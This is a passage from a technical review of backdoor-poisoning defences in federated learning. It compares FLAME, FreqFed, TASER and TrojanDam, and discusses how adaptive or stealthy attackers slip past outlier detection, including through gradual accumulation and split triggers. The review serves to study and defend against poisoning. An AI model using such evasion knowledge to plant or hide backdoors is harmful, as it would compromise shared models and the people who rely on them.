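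If the median is 5, a change of length 50 shrinks to a tenth of its size. The median includes the rejected clients' distances, but it stays within the range of honest distances as long as more than half of the clients are honest.

A careful attacker may still send a change that resembles the honest ones in both direction and length. FLAME therefore adds Gaussian noise to the combined model, with a standard deviation proportional to $S$, to disrupt any backdoor that remains. The noise can reduce accuracy, so FLAME uses clustering and clipping first so that less noise is needed. Nguyen's group prove that enough noise removes a backdoor from a linear model, but they rely on experiments for deep networks.

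### FreqFed and FLAME in the same tests

Fereidooni, Rieger and Sadeghi co-wrote both the FreqFed and FLAME papers, so the researchers who compared the two methods knew both well. In the backdoor tests, 25% of the clients were malicious, and both defences reduced attack success to 0% on all three datasets. In the untargeted tests, 49% were malicious. The table gives the model's accuracy.

| Attack | Dataset | No attack | No defence | FLAME | FreqFed |
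|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 56.0% | 85.6% | 86.5% |
| Backdoor | Reddit | 22.6% | 22.6% | 22.5% | 22.6% |
| Backdoor | Network traffic | 96.7% | 85.4% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Random labels | CIFAR-10 | 77.3% | 35.8% | 65.4% | 77.1% |
| Random labels | MNIST | 98.6% | 50.8% | 64.1% | 97.8% |
| Random labels | EMNIST | 81.4% | 13.4% | 61.1% | 81.2% |
| Optimised | CIFAR-10 | 77.3% | 10.0% | 68.7% | 77.1% |
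| Optimised | MNIST | 98.6% | 44.5% | 69.3% | 98.3% |
| Optimised | EMNIST | 81.4% | 4.9% | 54.1% | 81.3% |

FreqFed and FLAME perform almost equally well against backdoors. FLAME, DeepSight and FoolsGold also reduced attack success to 0% on all three datasets, although FoolsGold lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nine points. These results contradict Fereidooni and colleagues' claim that FreqFed was the only defence effective on all three. Because FLAME stopped every attack without a transform, these tests could show almost no benefit from the DCT.

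FreqFed did much better than FLAME against untargeted poisoning. With random labels, its accuracy was about 12 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 34 points higher on MNIST. FLAME was not designed for these attacks, which Nguyen's group set aside on the grounds that a server can detect them by testing the accuracy of the models it receives. Even so, FLAME's clustering step should have some effect on them, so the size of the gap needs an explanation.

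The minimum cluster size alone may explain it. Suppose 49 of 100 clients are malicious. FLAME needs a group of at least 51, so it can exclude every malicious client only if all 51 honest clients are grouped together. If one honest client has unusual data and falls outside the group, either the group includes a malicious client or no large enough group exists. With 25 malicious clients, as in the backdoor tests, FLAME can leave out 24 honest clients and still find a group of 51 that are all honest. FreqFed picks the largest group, with no stated requirement that it contain more than half the clients.

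FLAME also differs in its clipping and noise, so the gap could come from the cluster size, the clipping, the noise or the truncation. The noise seems unlikely to be the main cause, since FLAME lost at most one point of accuracy in the backdoor tests, although those tests used other attacks and fewer malicious clients, and shared only one dataset with the untargeted tests.

Running FreqFed once with its low-frequency coefficients and once with the untransformed weights, with everything else the same, would show what truncation contributes. The FreqFed experiments vary the attack, the share of malicious clients, the share of poisoned data and the differences between clients' data, but they don't include this comparison. A third run could put every client's weights in the same random order before the DCT. If FreqFed did equally well on the shuffled weights, its success could not depend on low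 frequencies in any meaningful sense.

### TASER and middle frequencies

Huang and Yang (2026), in *TASER*, also doubt that FreqFed improves on FLAME. They argue that the DCT is orthogonal and therefore preserves the geometry of the original updates. As the four-weight example shows, this holds only if all the coefficients are kept, and FreqFed drops about seven eighths of them. Their conclusion may still be right if the order of the weights is arbitrary, because truncation would then barely change the distances. Their experiments do not include FLAME, so they did not test this conclusion.

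Huang and Yang propose a different use of the DCT. Some recent attacks are stealthy, meaning that the malicious clients make their updates resemble honest ones. One such attack, PFedBA, adjusts the trigger so that learning the backdoor changes the model in nearly the same direction as learning the clean task. Huang and Yang claim that these attacks leave an unusual amount of energy in the middle frequencies.

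Huang and Yang's evidence is a plot that tracks 50 clean and 50 malicious clients over 400 rounds and marks which frequencies had high energy more often in one group than in the other. The differences were scattered for an older, less careful attack but more concentrated for the stealthy one, particularly in the middle of the range. Their explanation is that a stealthy attacker has to suppress high frequencies, which would look like outliers, and copy honest behaviour at low frequencies, leaving only the middle frequencies for the attack.

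As Huang and Yang describe it, PFedBA aligns whole gradients and doesn't treat low frequencies differently from high ones. A smooth loss, the measure of error that training reduces, changes gradually as the weights change. This doesn't make neighbouring entries of the gradient similar, so it doesn't support Huang and Yang's explanation that smoothness gives honest gradients their low-frequency energy.

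The claim does not necessarily conflict with FreqFed's focus on low frequencies, because the two methods use different frequency scales. FreqFed arranges the weights in a square, while TASER treats them as one long list. For example, a wave could go through 800 half-cycles along each row of FreqFed's 1,643 by 1,643 matrix and be the same in every row. FreqFed would count that wave as low-frequency and keep it. When the same matrix is read row by row as a list, the wave goes through about 1.3 million half-cycles out of a possible 2.7 million, which puts it near the middle of TASER's range.

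### How TASER selects coefficients

TASER is meant for swarms of drones that train a model together without a server. Each drone exchanges updates only with its neighbours. In each round it computes a gradient for each of several small batches of its own data, writes each gradient as a list and applies an orthonormal DCT. If $\hat g_b[k]$ is coefficient $k$ for batch $b$, the score of that coefficient is

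$$s[k] = \alpha\sum_b \hat g_b[k]^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\Big|\sum_b \hat g_b[k]\Big|.$$

The first term is large when the coefficient has high energy, and the second when it has the same sign in most batches. The drone requests only the highest-scoring coefficients from its neighbours, combines the replies and applies the inverse DCT to get its update. This saves bandwidth and limits a malicious neighbour to affecting only the coefficients that an honest drone has chosen from its own clean data.

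The balance between the two terms depends on the size of the gradients, because only one of them involves squares. Suppose that over four batches one coefficient is (2, 2, 2, 2) and another is (3, −3, 3, −3). If each term has a weight of 1, their scores are 24 and 36, so the inconsistent coefficient ranks higher. If all the gradients are a hundred times smaller, the scores are 0.0816 and 0.0036, and the order reverses.

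Huang and Yang tested TASER on CIFAR-10 and EMNIST with 200 clients, of which 20% were malicious and had poisoned 30% of their data. Ten clients took part in each of 100 rounds. Against PFedBA on CIFAR-10, keeping 10% of the coefficients reduced attack success to about 15% and lowered accuracy by no more than about 5%. Keeping 30% left the backdoor moderately effective, and keeping only 5% badly damaged the model. Attack success stayed below 20% across both datasets and both stealthy attacks they tried, and accuracy on EMNIST hardly changed.

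FreqFed did better than most of the other defences in these tests, but the attack success rate against it jumped whenever it selected a cluster with many attackers. Random client selection may partly explain this. With 40 malicious clients out of 200 and ten chosen per round, attackers are a majority in about 0.5% of rounds, so the chance of at least one such round in 100 is roughly 40%.

### Whether TASER's evidence depends on weight order

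TASER's score treats low, middle and high frequencies the same way. It would work equally well if someone shuffled the frequency labels, so its success is not evidence that backdoors are in the middle frequencies. That claim depends on the plot, which uses a single ordering of the weights.

A concentration of energy in the plot could come from the way software stores the weights. PyTorch, which Huang and Yang used, stores the nine weights of a 3 × 3 filter next to one another. If a backdoor slightly raised the central weight of many filters, the change would repeat every nine places in the list of weights. A DCT of $n$ weights would then show peaks near coefficients $2n/9$, $4n/9$, $6n/9$ and $8n/9$, two of which are close to the middle of the range. Storing the weights in another order would move or remove the peaks without changing the backdoor. The VGG-9 network in the CIFAR-10 tests belongs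 to a family that relies on 3 × 3 filters, though this doesn't prove that the filters caused the pattern.

Huang and Yang report no test with shuffled weights. They also do not compare TASER with a version that scores the untransformed gradient entries and keeps the top 10%. That version would still let honest clients decide which parts of an update to accept, and it could be just as effective. They note that stealthy backdoors are more sensitive than the clean task to small changes in a model, so discarding 90% of an update might weaken a backdoor whether or not the update first goes through a DCT.

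## What weight analysis can detect and where it fails

With or without the DCT, a server that compares client updates can detect attacks that leave no trace in any training sample. But comparing updates reveals much less about a detected attack than examining training samples does.

### What each kind of evidence reveals

The table compares the image detector of Zeng and colleagues, the two methods that use a model's response, and FreqFed.

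| | Image frequencies (Zeng and colleagues) | Model's response (FREAK, GraCeFul) | Client weights (FreqFed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the detector flags | An image | An image or a training text | A client's update |
| Random wrong labels on unaltered samples | Cannot detect them | Not tested | Detected in tests |
| Weights the attacker changed directly | Only when a triggered image reaches the model | FREAK: only when a triggered image reaches the model | Detected in tests |
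| Data in the experiments | Images | Images, text | Images, text, network traffic, speech, graphs |
| Points to the poisoned samples | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives an investigator an example of the trigger | Yes | Yes | No |

Weight analysis has its clearest advantage over image analysis in untargeted poisoning. If an attacker assigns labels at random but leaves the images unchanged, the image spectra remain ordinary and an image detector can't find the poisoning. Training on wrong labels still changes the weights differently from training on correct ones, so the client's update can stand out.

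Weight analysis also carries over easily to other kinds of data, because a server that compares weights does the same calculation whatever the model is for. An image detector, by contrast, relies on the similarity of neighbouring pixels, which has no counterpart in a list of token identifiers or a protein graph.

An update combines the effects of all of a client's examples over many training steps, and many different datasets could produce nearly the same update. When a server rejects an update, its operator therefore doesn't know which examples were responsible or what the trigger looks like. The operator also may not know whether the client was planting a backdoor, trying to lower the model's accuracy, or training honestly on data that someone else had poisoned. By contrast, a flagged photograph of a stop sign with a yellow square shows an investigator the trigger and can be traced to whoever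 supplied it.

### Judging a single model

FreqFed judges updates only by comparing them with one another, so it is useless to someone who downloads one finished model.

A frequency method for this case would have to transform one model's weights and determine from the coefficients alone whether the model has a backdoor. There may be no such method. Zhao and colleagues include none in their 2026 overview of frequency-based defences, which covers the image detector, MuScleLoRA and FreqFed, but the overview is short and could have omitted one. ZORRO comes closest because it gives each version of a model its own score, but it transforms the change between two versions and then ranks the scores of four versions.

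The main obstacle is that nobody knows what a clean model's coefficients should look like. They depend on the architecture and the arbitrary order of the neurons, so a defender would need a reference to compare them with. Detectors that examine a single model's weights without a frequency transform use two kinds of reference.

One is the rest of the same model. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, examine only the last layer, which computes a score for each class $c$:

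$$z_c = w_c\cdot h + b_c.$$

Here $h$ contains the features of the input, $w_c$ the weights for class $c$ and $b_c$ a constant. They found that the weights of the attacker's target class often have a clearly different distribution from those of the other classes, while clean networks rarely show this pattern. This makes sense because the target class has to get the highest score on triggered images from every other class. The method needs no data and very little computation, but it needs most classes to be unaffected, so an attack that made every class a target could leave no outlier.

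The defender can also use a collection of models already known to be clean or poisoned as a reference. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), the defender trains a classifier on the weights of these models and uses it to judge new ones. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or see the model's outputs, but someone has to train the reference models, including the poisoned ones. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, the weights must be consistently aligned before a linear classifier can use them reliably. This may be because neurons are numbered arbitrarily, so their order can differ between separately trained models. The report also describes the network's architecture and the difficulty of its task as important to how well weight analysis works.

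Statistics of the overall weight distribution are less promising. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes work by Ji and colleagues, who studied the distribution of a network's weights and concluded that static analysis cannot directly show whether someone has attacked the model. The result of Fields and colleagues is consistent with this because they compare classes within one layer instead of looking for an abnormal overall distribution. The survey also covers a method that matches weights against signatures of known attacks, but that method can find only attacks already in its library.

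### The honest-majority condition

In federated learning, FreqFed uses the other clients' models as its reference, so it needs an honest majority. Fereidooni and colleagues report that it may accept poisoned models once malicious clients make up 50% or more, particularly if those clients form the largest cluster. If ten honest and ten malicious clients form two equal clusters, the published algorithm does not specify which to keep, so the choice depends on the implementation. With nine honest and eleven malicious clients, the server would keep the eleven and reject all the honest ones. This is worse than no defence, because the malicious share of the average rises from 55% to 100%.

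The algorithm needs the largest cluster to be honest, and an honest majority doesn't guarantee this. Suppose 60 of 100 clients are honest but split into three clusters of 20 because their data differ. If the 40 malicious clients form one cluster, the server keeps that cluster. Outliers can also matter when the majority is narrow. If 51 honest clients form one cluster and 49 malicious clients form another, the malicious cluster becomes the largest once HDBSCAN labels three honest clients as noise.

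In Fereidooni and colleagues' tests, the honest clients stayed grouped together even when 49% of clients were malicious. But the analysis also requires the honest clients to have clean data, which they lacked in Zhao and colleagues' main tests.

### Honest clients with unusual data

A hospital that treats a rare disease may send an update unlike any other hospital's. A server that keeps only the largest cluster could reject this update in every round, and the model would never learn from the hospital's patients.

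FreqFed still worked when each client had images of only one class. Fereidooni and colleagues suggest that benign models group together because they are all trained for the same objective, while poisoned models must learn something new.

If several clients share each main class, these tests are less demanding than the hospital example in one respect, because no honest client is the only one with its main class. The paper measures accuracy over the whole test set, which can hide the loss of one client. If a rare class makes up 1% of the test images and only one client has examples of it, rejecting that client could reduce accuracy on the class to zero but lower overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. The perfect detection rates from the researchers' talk would rule out such losses only in those runs.

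Later experiments suggest that the problem is real. Dai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanDam*, tested FreqFed on CIFAR-10 and divided the images among clients with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to create uneven data. A smaller value of the distribution's parameter $\alpha$ makes the clients' data differ more. The baseline in the table only limits the length of each update. The ranges cover three versions of the same attack.

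| Data | Accuracy, length limit only | Accuracy, FreqFed | Loss with FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly even ($\alpha=0.9$) | 90.4% to 90.5% | 90.3% to 90.4% | 0.2 points or less |
| Uneven ($\alpha=0.5$) | 89.4% to 89.6% | 88.7% to 88.8% | 0.7 to 0.8 points |
| Very uneven ($\alpha=0.2$) | 87.9% to 88.2% | 84.2% to 85.0% | 2.9 to 3.9 points |

FreqFed lost more accuracy as the clients' data became more varied, which may be because it rejected honest clients with unusual data. Dai and colleagues do not report such rejections directly. FLAME lost a similar amount of accuracy on the most uneven data.

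### How FreqFed was tested against attackers who know about it

An attacker who knows how a defence works may be able to adapt to it, so Fereidooni and colleagues tested FreqFed against several adaptive attacks.

FreqFed reduced attack success to 0% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 even when malicious clients trained with a penalty on low-frequency differences from honest models. This held whether the attackers had the honest models or could only approximate them. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded at least 93.8% of the time. The researchers explain that planting the backdoor changed the low-frequency coefficients despite the penalty. The published results cover only one balance between planting the backdoor and avoiding detection, so they don't show whether another balance would have worked better for the attacker.

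FreqFed also withstood malicious clients that submitted nearly identical models to form a dense cluster. Attack success was 0% with 10% to 49% malicious clients, whether training began from a random model or a pre-trained one. The result is stronger because each honest client had images of only one class, which should have made the honest group more likely to split.

An attack that automatically adjusts its own constraints also failed against FreqFed in every configuration the researchers tried. A data-poisoning attack with a trigger at selected image frequencies failed too, but it does not target FreqFed, which transforms weights rather than images.

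The attempt to confine a backdoor to the high frequencies of the weights is much weaker evidence, because it never produced a working backdoor for FreqFed to detect. Accuracy on MNIST did recover to 96.6% with FreqFed, probably because the server rejected models that the attempt had damaged.

The group that designed FreqFed also designed these tests. Several reasonable attempts to evade the defence failed in these tests, but another group might find a better attack.

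### Independent tests of FreqFed

Dai and colleagues tested FreqFed itself, not just a similar method, so their experiments are a useful check. Ten of the 100 clients took part in each round. On CIFAR-10 the attack began at round 430, when the model was still improving, and most attacks continued for 600 rounds. The table shows attack success, and its first row averages the published results for 14 attacks by a single malicious client.

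| Test | Length limit only | FLAME | FreqFed | TrojanDam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average of 14 attacks | 77.5% | 78.0% | 70.9% | 14.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 network | 68.2% | 69.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 network | 92.8% | 76.5% | 53.6% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.2% | 63.8% | 60.9% | 0.3% |
| EMNIST | 99.2% | 100% | 100% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% malicious clients | 87.1% | 91.8% | 50.9% | 11.2% |
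| CIFAR-10, 40% malicious clients | 89.0% | 88.3% | 12.9% | 15.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% malicious, distributed trigger | 96.8% | 99.1% | 92.0% | 29.6% |

These results are far from the 0% that Fereidooni and colleagues reported for most backdoors, even though the two groups used some of the same attacks. FreqFed did better than FLAME in 10 of the 14 single-client tests, but usually not by enough to make the model safe. Its performance also varied greatly between networks. The semantic attack that failed completely on ResNet-34 succeeded 77.3% of the time in the main CIFAR-10 tests, which lasted 200 rounds longer.

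The length of the attack explains part of the difference. FreqFed detected about 80% of malicious updates in the first 100 rounds, but those it missed gradually changed the shared model, making later malicious updates harder to distinguish from honest ones. The distributed attack reached 60% success by round 300 even though FreqFed was catching about 90% of malicious updates. With four malicious clients in each round, those 300 rounds contained 1,200 malicious updates, so about 120 got through. A detection rate that would be excellent for screening a dataset once may be too low when the attacker can try again every round.

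FreqFed performed better with 40% malicious clients than with 20%, which seems backwards but may result from how it clusters updates. Four similar malicious updates among ten can form their own dense cluster, while one or two may be too few and may be grouped with the honest updates. With so few updates per round, the minimum cluster size probably matters a lot, and Dai's group may have used a different minimum than Fereidooni and colleagues did.

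Dai and colleagues were testing FreqFed as a competitor to their own defence, TrojanDam. In TrojanDam, the server trains the shared model on unrelated images with random labels before sending it out, to occupy neurons that honest training rarely uses and that a backdoor could otherwise take over. It does not try to detect malicious updates. The researchers chose long attacks that begin early in training because these are difficult for detectors, so the comparison may favour TrojanDam. Such attacks are still plausible, since a malicious client in a real system could take part for months.

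Dai and colleagues' results contradict Fereidooni and colleagues' claim about settings where most clients are honest and have clean data, because both groups assumed that malicious clients were a minority. Zhao and colleagues, and Huang and Yang, also reported failures when they ran FreqFed as a baseline for their own methods, but those failures do not contradict the claim.

*SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) helps with interpreting some of these figures. Earlier studies of distributed attacks compared several attackers who each had part of a trigger with one attacker who had all of it, so they split the trigger and added attackers at the same time. Lian, Zeng and Wang separated the two changes in 875 training runs and found that most of the advantage came from having more attackers. The four aggregation defences they tested filtered out updates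 with split and complete triggers about equally well, so splitting a trigger did not by itself hide the updates.

They also found that a model trained on pieces of a trigger often responds to a single piece. The median success rate for the best single piece was 86% of the rate for the full trigger, compared with 19% for models trained on the full trigger. A test that uses only the full trigger can therefore miss part of what the model has learned. Fereidooni and colleagues report one success rate for their distributed attack and no separate results for the pieces.

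### The Hammer and Anvil argument

A more general objection applies to every defence that looks for outliers. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, argue that such a defence must accept updates that are close enough to honest ones, or it would reject the honest ones too. They measure closeness by the distance between the expected honest update and the expected malicious update:

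$$\delta = \big\|\,\mathbb{E}[\bar u_{\text{honest}}]-\mathbb{E}[\bar u_{\text{malicious}}]\,\big\|_2,$$

where each $\bar u$ is the average update of one group. Outlier detection works when $\delta$ is above some value $\delta_1$, and below a possibly lower value, malicious updates pass.

A malicious update that differs little enough from honest ones will escape detection, but it may still help plant a backdoor because small changes can add up over many rounds. Suppose a malicious update differs from the honest average by a distance of 1 and makes up a tenth of each round's average. It shifts the model by 0.1 per round, so 200 rounds in the same direction shift it by 20, unless honest training reverses some of the change. The gradual failure of FreqFed in Dai and colleagues' tests is consistent with such accumulation.

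Fenaux and colleagues tested the argument with attackers who know the defence and see all the honest updates before sending their own. They did not test FreqFed, and the closest defence they tested was FLAME. On CIFAR-10, two malicious clients out of 20 achieved an attack success rate of 55.6% against FLAME, and eight achieved 98.3%. FreqFed relies on the same kind of comparison but lacks FLAME's clipping and noise, so there is good reason to expect a similar weakness. This is only an expectation, particularly because, in Fereidooni and colleagues' own tests, FreqFed withstood attackers who had the honest models.

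The theory also simplifies the defences it describes by assuming that a larger $\delta$ always makes detection easier. $\delta$ is a straight-line distance, and many detectors measure something else. For example, a defence that compares only the directions of updates cannot detect a change in an update's length. The propositions are therefore better understood as a guide to designing defences than as proofs about any particular one.

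### Removing what detection misses

Fenaux and colleagues propose to combine outlier detection with a step that removes weak backdoors. After combining the accepted updates into a model $w$, the server fine-tunes it on a small set of clean data $f$. They describe the result as

$$w_\tau = (1-\gamma)\,w + \gamma\,T(w,f),$$

where $T(w,f)$ is the model after training on the clean data and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how far the server moves toward it. If the malicious updates have changed the model only slightly, this can erase the backdoor. A backdoor with a large effect on the weights is harder to remove without also damaging what the model learned from honest clients.

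Fine-tuning therefore works for $\delta$ below some value $\delta_2$, while detection works above $\delta_1$. If $\delta_2$ is at least as large as $\delta_1$, no value of $\delta$ lets the attacker evade both. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pairs of defences meet this condition. Neither defence is enough alone. Against fine-tuning without detection, a single malicious client achieved 87.5% attack success.

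The tests of the combination used CIFAR-10, with up to eight malicious clients out of 20. In the table, Krum chooses the update closest to its neighbours, and Multi-Metrics ranks updates by several distance measures. Median of means averages updates in small groups and takes the median of those averages. The last two columns give results with the number of malicious clients shown in the third column, or with eight if no number up to eight was enough.

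| Defence | Malicious clients needed to break it alone | Needed with fine-tuning | Attack success with fine-tuning | Accuracy with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Length limit | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

The first three combinations also held up on more uneven data and on MNIST, and Fenaux and colleagues describe them as undefeated. They appear to count a defence as broken only when attack success exceeds 50%. By that standard, Multi-Metrics with fine-tuning is undefeated even though the model still gives more than a third of triggered images the attacker's label. The other two rows show that adding fine-tuning alone is not enough, because there may be a gap between the ranges in which the two parts work.

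The protection also reduces accuracy. With eight malicious clients, accuracy was 84.6% without a defence and between 5 and 10 percentage points lower with the three successful combinations. For FLAME, about half of that loss was already present without fine-tuning.

The method also needs clean data. The main experiments used 2,000 images, or 4% of the training set, which is slightly less than an average client holds. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a set of standard tests for attacks and defences in federated learning, object that giving the server clean data contradicts the privacy guarantees that motivate federated learning. Fenaux and colleagues reply that the data could come from public sources, from users who agree to share it, or from a trusted client that does the fine-tuning itself. A group of hospitals could probably appoint one member to do the fine-tuning. A company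 that trains on private messages from millions of phones would have more difficulty finding suitable data, because public text may differ from what people type and no single user's messages represent everyone's.
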